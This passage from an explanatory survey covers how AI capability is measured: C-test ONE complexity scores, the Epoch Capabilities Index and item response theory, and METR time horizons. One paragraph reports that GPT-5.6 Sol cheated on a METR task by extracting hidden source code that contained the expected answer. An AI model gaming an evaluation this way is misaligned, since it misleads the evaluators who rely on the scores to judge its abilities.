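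The −0.48 is also a fairer guide than the −0.79 to how well the test grades problems at the frontier. Qwen3-14B continued 15 of the 51 items without any hint, and the examinees solved these 86% of the time. The difference between such easy items and the rest accounts for a good part of the overall correlation.

### Changing the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo repeated the work with two other reference machines, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning. Qwen3-8B is a smaller model from the same family as Qwen3-14B, while Phi-4-reasoning is about as large as Qwen3-14B but comes from a different developer.

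| | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquestionable items | 71 | 80 | 76 |
| Certified items | 51 | 38 | 32 |
| Correlation of Kt with success | −0.79 | −0.72 | −0.53 |
| Hardest certified item, in bits | 380 | 187 | 190 |

The weaker machines certify fewer items mainly because they can't carry out a complicated rule even when given it in full. They also need longer hints. One series takes the months, spells them backwards, keeps three letters and adds a number (yra1, yra2, hcr3). Qwen3-14B continued it after the hint "Month names reversed", so the item's difficulty with that model is 50 bits. The other two needed the whole rule, so its difficulty is 114 bits with Qwen3-8B and 128 with Phi-4-reasoning.

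Changing the machine can even reverse which of two items is harder. A running total of the units in the daily Islamic prayers has a difficulty of 12 bits with Qwen3-14B and 103 bits with Phi-4-reasoning, while the series o-1, o-2, o-3 has a difficulty of 66 bits with Qwen3-14B and 8 bits with Phi-4-reasoning. Over the 28 items that both machines certify, the rank correlation between the two sets of difficulties is about 0.67.

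The examinees nevertheless keep nearly the same ranking whichever machine sets the difficulties, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. Hernández-Orallo takes this as a sign that the scale does not merely reflect the gaps in one model's knowledge. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because every ranking uses the same answers, and the examinees differ so widely in how many items they solve that almost any sensible scoring would rank them similarly.

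He also gave the 28 shared items to the two reference machines, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning. The difficulties computed with each machine predicted that machine's successes better than those computed with the other. The correlation was higher by 0.18 for Qwen3-14B and by 0.07 for Phi-4-reasoning. For the twelve ordinary examinees, the two sets of difficulties predicted about equally well. A reference machine therefore has an advantage on its own test, so he leaves it out of the rankings.

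*Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), a paper on logical complexity, objects more generally that measures of this type still need an arbitrary choice. The theorem that all universal machines agree up to a constant only moves that choice from the description language to the way a mind encodes objects. In C-test ONE, the choice is of a language model and the text it was trained on. Hernández-Orallo defends this as a deliberate gain, since what is simple for a model trained on human writing is roughly what people find simple. That is a good reason to prefer Qwen3-14B to a toy computer, but it doesn't help to choose between Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning.

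### Is a bit a unit of ability?

Hernández-Orallo argues that measuring ability in bits makes it meaningful to call one system twice as able as another, because bits, unlike the scales of item response theory, have a true zero. Measurement theorists call a scale with a true zero, such as length or temperature in kelvin, a *ratio scale*.

If he is right, abilities from different reference machines should be proportional, just as temperatures in kelvin are proportional to those on any other scale that starts at absolute zero. He fitted a straight line to the abilities from each pair of machines. The intercepts differed from zero by 7, 1 and 3 bits, all within the margin of error. Abilities under Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, so an ability in bits means little without the name of the reference machine.

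The two small models contribute much to this result because their abilities are close to zero under every machine, which keeps the lines near the origin. Without them, the lines are still compatible with zero, but the margins are wider.

Proportional scales also don't show what a doubling of ability means. If each bit doubles the search effort, the 20 bits between Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol correspond to about a million times as much effort. But neither model searches at random, and no experiment has yet linked a bit of ability to a specific amount of actual computation. Hernández-Orallo calls his comparison only an empirical check, and proposes testing abilities against the computing power used to train and run models.

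### The range above the strongest model

The fitted curve for GPT-5.6 Sol falls to one third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item is at 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the 190-bit range between them a *supraintelligence window*, in which the test could still separate models stronger than any tested so far.

One item in the window, at 303 bits, names the snooker balls in order and attaches a number to each. The number comes from multiplying the term's position by the ball's value, squaring the result, adding up the digits, adding the position, reversing the digits and halving the result if it is even. Qwen3-14B could not discover the rule from 60 terms, but it could follow the rule as Gemini wrote it, so a weak model can certify an item that stronger models fail. Examinees failed all 36 attempts, and in most of them they continued the colours correctly but got the numbers wrong.

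Only ten items fall in this range, seven of them below 260 bits, two at 303 and one at 380. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten on most of its attempts. The 95% interval for that proportion runs from 3% to 56%, so its true success rate there could well be above one third. The lower edge of the window therefore depends more on the fitted curve than on these ten items.

The window also depends on the reference machine, since only Qwen3-14B certified these ten items. The window for GPT-5.6 Sol is 9 bits wide with Phi-4-reasoning, but there is no window with Qwen3-8B because the fitted curve is still above one third at the hardest item.

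Two of the ten items are probably rated too difficult. The rules that certified them spell out whole lists, such as the weekdays and the building materials of the three little pigs, which raises their computed difficulty. The six strongest examinees solved these two items on 78% and 61% of their attempts, and a longer search for hints lowered both difficulties. On seven of the other eight items, each of these six examinees failed most attempts, so the range contains very hard problems, even if their exact positions are doubtful.

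The computed difficulty can also be too low. A rule that takes the first byte of a standard cryptographic hash is short to state and quick for a computer to run, but the terms it produces give no clue to the rule. The test contains no such item because the reference machine has to work everything out in writing and can't compute a hash that way, though a reference machine with access to a computer could certify one.

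### English series only

Every item is a series in English, and Western culture dominates the themes. The most common themes among the valid items are cuisine, farming, sport, law and folklore. When the pipeline uses a famous text, it accepts only works written in English and published before 1900. An examinee that already knows such lists does not need the bits it would take to state them. Hernández-Orallo includes this knowledge on purpose, and says that other composers and reference machines could produce the test for other languages and cultures.

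He suggests using small games as the next step after series, and measuring a game's difficulty by the Kt of a way to win it.

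## Difficulty inferred from which systems succeed

A test like C-test ONE works only if someone can write a rule that solves each item. Nobody can do that for a bug in a large program or a question about contract law, so for most AI benchmarks the only evidence of difficulty is how systems perform on the items. *Population-based difficulty* rates an item by which agents in a sample succeed on it. Researchers usually obtain it by fitting a logistic IRT model to a table of results.

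Researchers began inferring difficulty from AI systems' results around 2016. *py-irt* (2022), a software library for fitting item response models, cites work from that year in which Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and others treated classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) as the test-takers and single examples as the items. Lalor, Wu and Yu built a scale from people's answers in the same year. In *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019), they replaced the people with a crowd of neural networks and compared the difficulties estimated from each group. The usual estimation method could not handle response tables that large, so they used *variational inference*, a faster approximation.

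### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats a whole benchmark as if it were one item. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out its equation:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. The equation is the two-parameter item response model with a percentage score in place of a right or wrong answer. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope reflects how much the questions within a benchmark differ in difficulty. If they differ a lot, the average score rises slowly with capability.

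The 2025 fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. Ho and colleagues fitted the model by minimising the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values. They set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. The public index rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

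Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models whose ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty, but it quickly becomes less useful for comparing weaker or stronger models. WeirdML separates models less sharply but works over a much wider range of ability.

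### Linking benchmarks that no model shares

Many pairs of models in the table have no benchmark in common, and the fit compares them through other models. In an invented example, an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1. Model X took only the easy one and scored 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model Y took both. It scored 90% on the easy one, which puts it about 22 points above that benchmark (ln 9 divided by 0.1), and 10% on the hard one, which puts it about 22 points below. The two benchmarks are therefore about 44 points apart. Model Z took only the hard one and scored 50%, so it is about 44 points more capable than X.

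The calculation assumed known slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 0.2, the gap would be 33 points, and Y's two scores are not enough to determine which slope is right. Estimating the slopes requires scores from several models at different levels on both benchmarks. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped every model with three scores or fewer, and Epoch now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

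*Epoch AI*, a set of third-party notes on the organisation of that name, reports that Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch's index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic's figures are not directly comparable with Epoch's because too few results connect these benchmarks with the public data.

### The Bayesian version

In 2026 Epoch replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best value. One reason for the change, according to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, was to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. The published index for an AI model is the average over the plausible values for its capability. It comes with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the capability if the Bayesian model's assumptions hold. The fit does not use an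 AI model's release date, developer or computing power.

Each benchmark now has its own noise level, $\sigma_b$. If $\mu$ is the expected score, actual scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of $2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. The scores of the two anchor models are fixed, so they have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. For example, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7, with an interval from 140.9 to 143.7.

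### What a good result on a hard benchmark is worth

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives hard benchmarks more weight only in a limited sense. Epoch AI suggests such weighting when it tells users that "performance on harder benchmarks is more informative about general capability". Its launch announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, also suggests it by listing "difficulty-based task weighting" among the key features.

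Difficulty matters fully when models have taken different benchmarks, as it does for agents that take different items. When models have taken the same benchmarks, the answer depends on how the fit treats errors. In the 2025 version, leaving aside the small penalty, a model's capability is the value at which

$$\sum_b \alpha_b\,\mu_b(1-\mu_b)\,(s_b-\mu_b)=0$$

where $s_b$ is the model's score on benchmark $b$ and $\mu_b$ is the score that the equation predicts. The weight of a benchmark is its slope times $\mu_b(1-\mu_b)$, which is largest when the predicted score is 50%. So the benchmarks that count most are those closest to the model's own level. For the strongest models these are usually the hardest ones, because the strongest models have nearly full marks on the rest. For a weak model they are the easy ones.

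The table shows this for four invented models and two benchmarks with difficulties of 130 and 150 and slopes of 0.1. The last column gives each model's most likely capability under the current treatment of noise, with $\sigma_b=0.1$ for both benchmarks.

| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark | Capability, least squares | Capability, current noise model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 90% | 30% | 144.3 | 145.3 |
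| G | 70% | 50% | 146.9 | 145.4 |
| H | 70% | 10% | 135.7 | 134.7 |
| K | 50% | 30% | 133.1 | 134.6 |

F and G have the same average, but least squares ranks G higher because it did better on the harder benchmark. H and K also have the same average, but in that pair the model that did better on the *easier* benchmark ranks higher. Both differences almost vanish under the current version. Noise is now smaller near 0% and 100%, so an error there counts for more, which roughly cancels the factor $\mu_b(1-\mu_b)$. The remaining weights depend on the slope and the noise level, and a benchmark with half the noise counts about four times as much. For scores away from 0% and 100%, this is close to Birnbaum's result for the two-parameter model, in which difficulty does not affect the weights.

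Close to the ends of the scale, the current version has a different problem. Its noise model cannot produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch lowers such scores to 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. This is because the formula uses the logarithm of the odds, which is 6.9 for 99.9% but only 4.6 for 99%. If a system is expected to score 95% on a benchmark with a noise level of 0.1 and gets everything right, the result counts almost three times as strongly in its favour with a cap of 99.9% as with a cap of 99%.

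Epoch's claim about information is more defensible as a claim about precision. A benchmark, like a single item, measures capability precisely only near its own difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses the index's equation with constant noise, and under that version the uncertainty about a model's capability is more than five times as wide at an expected score of 95% as at 50%. Hard benchmarks are therefore more informative about frontier models, which score near the maximum on easy ones.

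Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the weights also depend on how benchmarks are divided. If someone splits a benchmark into two parts of similar difficulty and enters them separately, it counts double, even though the models' answers are the same.

### How well the index predicts

The fitted curves account for an average of 71% of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.71$) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well one number per model summarises the scores used in the fit, not how well it would forecast results on a new benchmark.

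Ho and colleagues also compared capability with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, and it had an $R^2$ of 0.85 on the rest. Most single benchmarks had lower values, with a median of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough models in common with METR's data. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models.

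The correlation of 0.85 is the best evidence that the index captures something beyond the benchmarks it combines. However, both measures rose steadily over the same few years, and any two quantities that do so will correlate, so this is weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.85 would normally be. A stricter test would compare models released at about the same time.

The index's errors also differ by company. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and several did worse than it predicts on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things.

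### Where the leading models stand

Claude Fable 5.2 set the record in November 2026 with a score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had shared first place, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had 166 each (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, a bigger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fable 5.2's expected score is 91% on a benchmark like WeirdML in Epoch's example and over 99% on one like ARC-AGI, so neither would provide much information about its ability.

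The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year.

Epoch also publishes scores for single domains. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, these keep the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimate each model's capability from the benchmarks in one domain. When GPT-6 Astra took the overall lead with 166, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Fable 5.1 had 164 overall but 167 for software engineering. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on which benchmarks are used to estimate capability, even though every benchmark is on the same scale.

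### Fitting single questions

An index built from benchmark averages discards information about which questions a system got right. For mathematics, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* keeps this information by fitting the two-parameter model to individual questions from several competitions and benchmarks.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) did the same on a much larger scale in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026 and used 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Their four-parameter model adds a ceiling to the guessing floor. The ceiling, called *feasibility*, is the chance that even an extremely able model succeeds. One neural network estimates the abilities, another estimates the item parameters, and the logistic formula combines the two.

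Zhou and colleagues found no benchmark that did well on every property. Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, had the best overall rank but came ninth of eleven for feasibility. The benchmarks were also too easy for the best models, which had abilities above 3, while many items had difficulties near 1. Many items had unusually high guessing floors, which may mean the models had seen the answers in training. Low ceilings were common in the science benchmarks GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that badly specified questions are the cause.

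However, these estimates come from only twelve language models, eight strong and four weak. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 4,096 patterns, so on average ten items share each pattern and can't be distinguished by their answers. The guessing floor is even less certain, since it describes performance at low ability and only four models were weak. Zhou and colleagues checked stability by refitting the item response model to random subsets of the items, and the new difficulties correlated with the original ones at between 0.74 and 0.95. But every refit used answers from the same twelve language models, so the check provides little evidence about the results other language models would give.

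The ability estimates are more reliable, because each is based on thousands of answers. When Zhou and colleagues estimated abilities separately from two halves of the test data, their method ranked the models the same way each time. Most of the conventional methods changed the order of only one of the 66 pairs of models.

Zhou and colleagues also used the parameters to choose items. Among the strong models, rankings from all 41,871 items hardly agreed with rankings from human preferences, with a Kendall correlation of 0.24. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they reverse. Rankings from the 1,000 most informative items reached 0.90. These values correspond to seven models, which form 21 pairs, so the number of pairs in the same order as the human rankings rose from 13 to 20. The 1,000 items with the highest discrimination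 gave a correlation of only 0.38, and all the strong models got practically the same score on them. In a sample with eight strong models and four weak ones, the items that discriminate best are those that separate the two groups.

Shortening tests is the most common practical use of item-level IRT. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) compared IRT with random sampling and with grouping questions on which models tend to succeed or fail together. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied it to 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. It predicted models' results from 1–3% of the questions (roughly 50 to 160) and tested the selections on models left out of the fit. A short test only has to reproduce the score on the long one, whatever that score measures, so this use requires little of the difficulty scale.

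### Ability and difficulty define each other

Epoch describes a model as capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark as difficult if capable models score badly on it. This apparent circularity is not a logical fault, because the equation can fit the scores badly. The 2025 fit had 253 free parameters (a capability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, minus two for fixing the scale's zero and unit) and about five times as many scores, so a good fit was not guaranteed, and the fit is partly poor on GeoBench.

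Because population-based difficulty is inferred from the models' own results, it can't explain why models fail. If most models score badly on a benchmark, its tasks may require more ability, or developers may not have trained for them. Once developers start to train for the benchmark, its estimated difficulty can fall even though its questions are the same. Epoch concedes that optimising for particular benchmarks can make it overestimate some models, and cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch says it runs many tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which reduces the effect of selective reporting but not the effect of training for the test.

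*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) presents the mutual dependence as an advantage. It argues that an item's average failure rate is a poor measure of difficulty, because difficulty should also depend on the ability of the models that fail the item. This is right when models have taken different items, and the ability of the models that fail can matter in the two-parameter model too. But under the Rasch model, if every model has taken every item, the number of failures alone determines how the items rank in difficulty.

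### The scale moves with the population

Epoch AI refits the index to all the data whenever new results arrive, so a model's score may shift even if its own results have not changed. Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's comparison and 166 in the October brief. The anchors fix only the scale's zero and unit, so every other model's score can still change, and Epoch says it may revisit the anchors too.

If the IRT model is correct, adding systems changes the estimated differences in difficulty between items but not the true ones. Defenders of IRT can therefore treat small shifts as ordinary statistical error, which shrinks as data accumulate. This defense fails if different items are hard for different kinds of system, because the estimated order of difficulty then depends on how many systems of each kind are in the data.

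The mix of systems used to estimate difficulty is often not chosen deliberately. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, using results for 1,000 models from a public leaderboard. These included 869 distinct models but only 50 combinations of model family and size. The paper calls this redundancy harmless for the item parameters, but that seems too optimistic, because a hundred variants of one model family tend to share the same weaknesses and so don't provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence about which questions are hard.

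Epoch says that in theory a 10-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. On a given benchmark, 10 points always multiply the odds of success by the same factor, about 2.2 for a slope of 0.08 and 8.2 for a slope of 0.21. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, and that without such units nobody can settle whether progress is speeding up. Epoch's steps are equal only by convention, because it uses a logistic curve. Another curve would keep the order of the models but could change how 14 points a year compares with 6.

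### Items that no system solves

If every agent in the table fails an item, the data show only that the item is too hard for all of them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes that the item's estimated difficulty then goes to infinity. The estimate for an item that every agent solves goes to negative infinity.

A Bayesian fit returns a finite difficulty, but much of that value comes from the prior, the distribution of difficulties that the researcher assumes beforehand. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, all the agents have ability 0, and all of them fail an item under the Rasch model. The most probable difficulty is about 1.8 with twelve agents and about 5.2 with a thousand, whether the item is a trivially defective question or a famous open problem.

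Whole benchmarks have a milder form of this problem. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models score well on them and most of the data lie on the flat part of the curve. Population-based difficulty is therefore least reliable just above the level of the best current models, where C-test ONE could still rank unsolved items by computed difficulty.

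Epoch AI includes old benchmarks that current models have mastered, such as GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, to extend the scale down to weaker models, as it explained in a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Nobody can extend the scale upwards in the same way until some model starts to succeed on harder benchmarks.

### How many systems a fit needs

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the precision of item parameters depends mainly on the number of test-takers, and that AI researchers have tens or hundreds of distinct models, while educational testers have large samples of people. Under the Rasch model, the information formula gives a standard error for an item's difficulty of 2 divided by the square root of the number of agents, even in the best case, where every agent's ability exactly matches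 that difficulty. The error is 0.04 with 3,000 people, 0.2 with 100 models and 0.58 with twelve models, and adding more questions doesn't reduce it.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied the problem by simulation. They took realistic item parameters and distributions of capability from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial tables of results under three IRT models, and checked how well the estimates recovered the truth. Across 18,000 conditions, they compared four estimation tools:

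- marginal maximum likelihood, the standard method that averages over a distribution of ability
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameter values
- variational inference, the approximation that Lalor, Wu and Yu adopted
- a neural estimator of the type that Zhou and colleagues used

The classical methods can become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scale can give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there are few models, or when the models' capabilities are not normally distributed. AI samples often have both problems. For example, a sample might contain eight strong models and four weak ones. The simulation also favors IRT because its artificial results came from the type of model that the tools assume, and real results can break those assumptions.

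*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* offers some evidence on the other side. It used twelve models spread evenly over the range of capability, with a few extra from the top and bottom, and its difficulty estimates stayed stable when it left out one model at a time. Choosing models for their spread is better than taking whatever a leaderboard contains. But leaving out one model in twelve is a small change, and estimates can be stable without being accurate. The paper also uses the estimates to describe how difficulty is distributed over a whole benchmark, where errors in single items matter less.

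In another defence of IRT, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) argues that simple averages produce seriously misleading rankings when systems have taken different items and the items differ widely in difficulty, and that IRT recovers the right order. The Epoch index is in this situation, with four fifths of its table empty, so even an imprecise correction for difficulty may well be better than none. But when all the systems have taken all the items, this argument is no reason to prefer IRT to a simple average.

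Some of the shortage of data is avoidable. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* proposes scoring answers, where possible, by the probability a model assigns to the correct option instead of as right or wrong, which distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless guess. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI evaluation needs results for individual items, which many benchmark developers do not publish. Ho and colleagues gave this lack of published results as their reason for working with averages.

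## Difficulty measured in human working time

An IRT scale fitted to AI systems' results has arbitrary units and can shift when someone adds new systems. METR instead measures difficulty in human working time, which does not depend on AI systems. A system's *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. This is a point on an agent characteristic curve whose difficulty axis is the logarithm of human working time. How long the AI system takes does not affect its horizon.

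### Timing the people

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt. According to The Decoder, for example, training a classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists deliberate attacks takes about four hours. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems.

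The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the task counts as one hour, which is their average on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

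The people METR hires don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the hired professionals on tasks from maintaining METR's code.

A task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

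### The fitted curve

METR runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $p_j(t)$ is system $j$'s chance of success, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta_j\log_2 t$$

The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero, $2^{\alpha_j/\beta_j}$. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of $2^{1.39/\beta_j}$, since the odds of success there are 4 to 1 and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. With a slope $\beta_j$ of 0.6, each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by 45%, and a system with a 50% horizon of 160 minutes has an 80% horizon of 32 minutes.

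A model with a 50% success rate at some task length may succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. Human time therefore leaves out much of what makes a particular task hard for GPT-5.

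When each system has its own slope, succeeding on more short tasks can lower its 50% horizon. Lewis describes an experiment that changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes. Its horizon fell by about a quarter, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

METR has also tried a single slope for all systems, and Nguyen and Fithian confirm that this predicts unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every system, so both horizons rank systems in the same order. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 would then no longer rank in opposite orders on the two horizons.

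### Weights for families of tasks

Some of METR's tasks are variants of one another. The 228 tasks in the suite that METR used until autumn 2026 form 79 families, and a system that can do one task in a family can often do the others. To stop large families from dominating the fit, METR divides the weight of each task by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a family with only one task, instead of 16 times as much, as it would if all tasks had equal weight.

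The square root is a compromise between these two, and the test results don't determine which of the three is right. As with domains, the weights depend on how the designers divide tasks into families. Splitting the family of 16 into two families of eight raises the total weight of its tasks from 4 to 5.7.

### The latest horizons

The measure first appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The published 50% horizons in the table come from different versions of METR's suite, so small differences between them mean little.

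| AI system | 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| o3 | about 110 minutes | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 53 minutes | Lewis |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | Lewis |
| Claude Mythos Preview | above 16 hours | The Decoder |

METR gave no precise figure for Mythos Preview, because only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. When few tasks are hard enough to challenge a system, its estimate also depends more on details of the analysis. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting method. The correction lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less.

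METR's horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it treated cheating. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers the task suite reliable. Excluding these attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

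METR has resumed its series since Nguyen and Fithian wrote that it ended with Mythos in May 2026. On 20 November, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which means it grows roughly tenfold a year.

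The new suite includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a working week therefore describes what the models can do when success is easy to check, and is weak evidence of how well they do open-ended work.

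### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a *spline*, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, which they did not allow to fall as human time rises:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

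The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI, and all 26 systems share it. METR had tried splines before, but they did not improve on the straight line, probably because METR fitted a separate spline for each system.

A second version is a full item response model. It resembles the Rasch model, since all tasks have the same slope, but it also uses human time and task families to explain the difficulty $b_i$ of each task:

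$$b_i=f(\log_2 t_i)+u_{F(i)}+e_i$$

Here $u_{F(i)}$ is how much harder or easier all tasks in the family $F(i)$ are than their lengths suggest, and $e_i$ is the corresponding amount specific to task $i$. The typical size of these amounts is estimated from the data, so the fit no longer needs the square-root weights.

The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to have the same result. In the data, 83% of the sets of runs by one system on one task are all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Six runs of the same task therefore provide much less information than single runs of six different tasks.

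In both versions, $f$ is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI systems than a typical 2-minute one. Outside this stretch, difficulty clearly rises with task length.

Equal multiples of time therefore don't correspond to equal gains in ability. Suppose difficulty rises by 0.1 units per doubling of time on the flat stretch and by 1 unit per doubling above it. Ability then has to rise by about 0.33 units to increase the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes, and by about 3.3 units to increase it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The two steps are the same size on METR's chart because both multiply the horizon by ten.

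To check the new curves, Nguyen and Fithian fitted them to four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest, leaving out each fifth in turn. They scored the predictions' accuracy in four ways, each under all three ways of weighting families. Both versions of the curve beat the shared-slope straight line on all 12 combinations. Most of the improvement comes from systems of about GPT-4's level, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the improvement is within the margin of error, so the evidence depends on pooling them.

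For the strongest systems, the straight line and the splines are nearly the same, so the flat stretch is mainly a reason to distrust comparisons among older models. These include estimates of how fast horizons grew while those of the best models were within that stretch. Longer tasks could contain another flat or steep stretch that a straight-line fit would not reveal.

Nguyen and Fithian then compared METR's published horizons with the abilities $\alpha_j$ from the item response model. After rescaling, the abilities match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2=0.996$), and visibly better than that model's horizons do. The flat stretch affects only part of the range, while each system's ability estimate uses its results on every task. METR's chart may therefore show ability well but have slightly wrong times on its axis.

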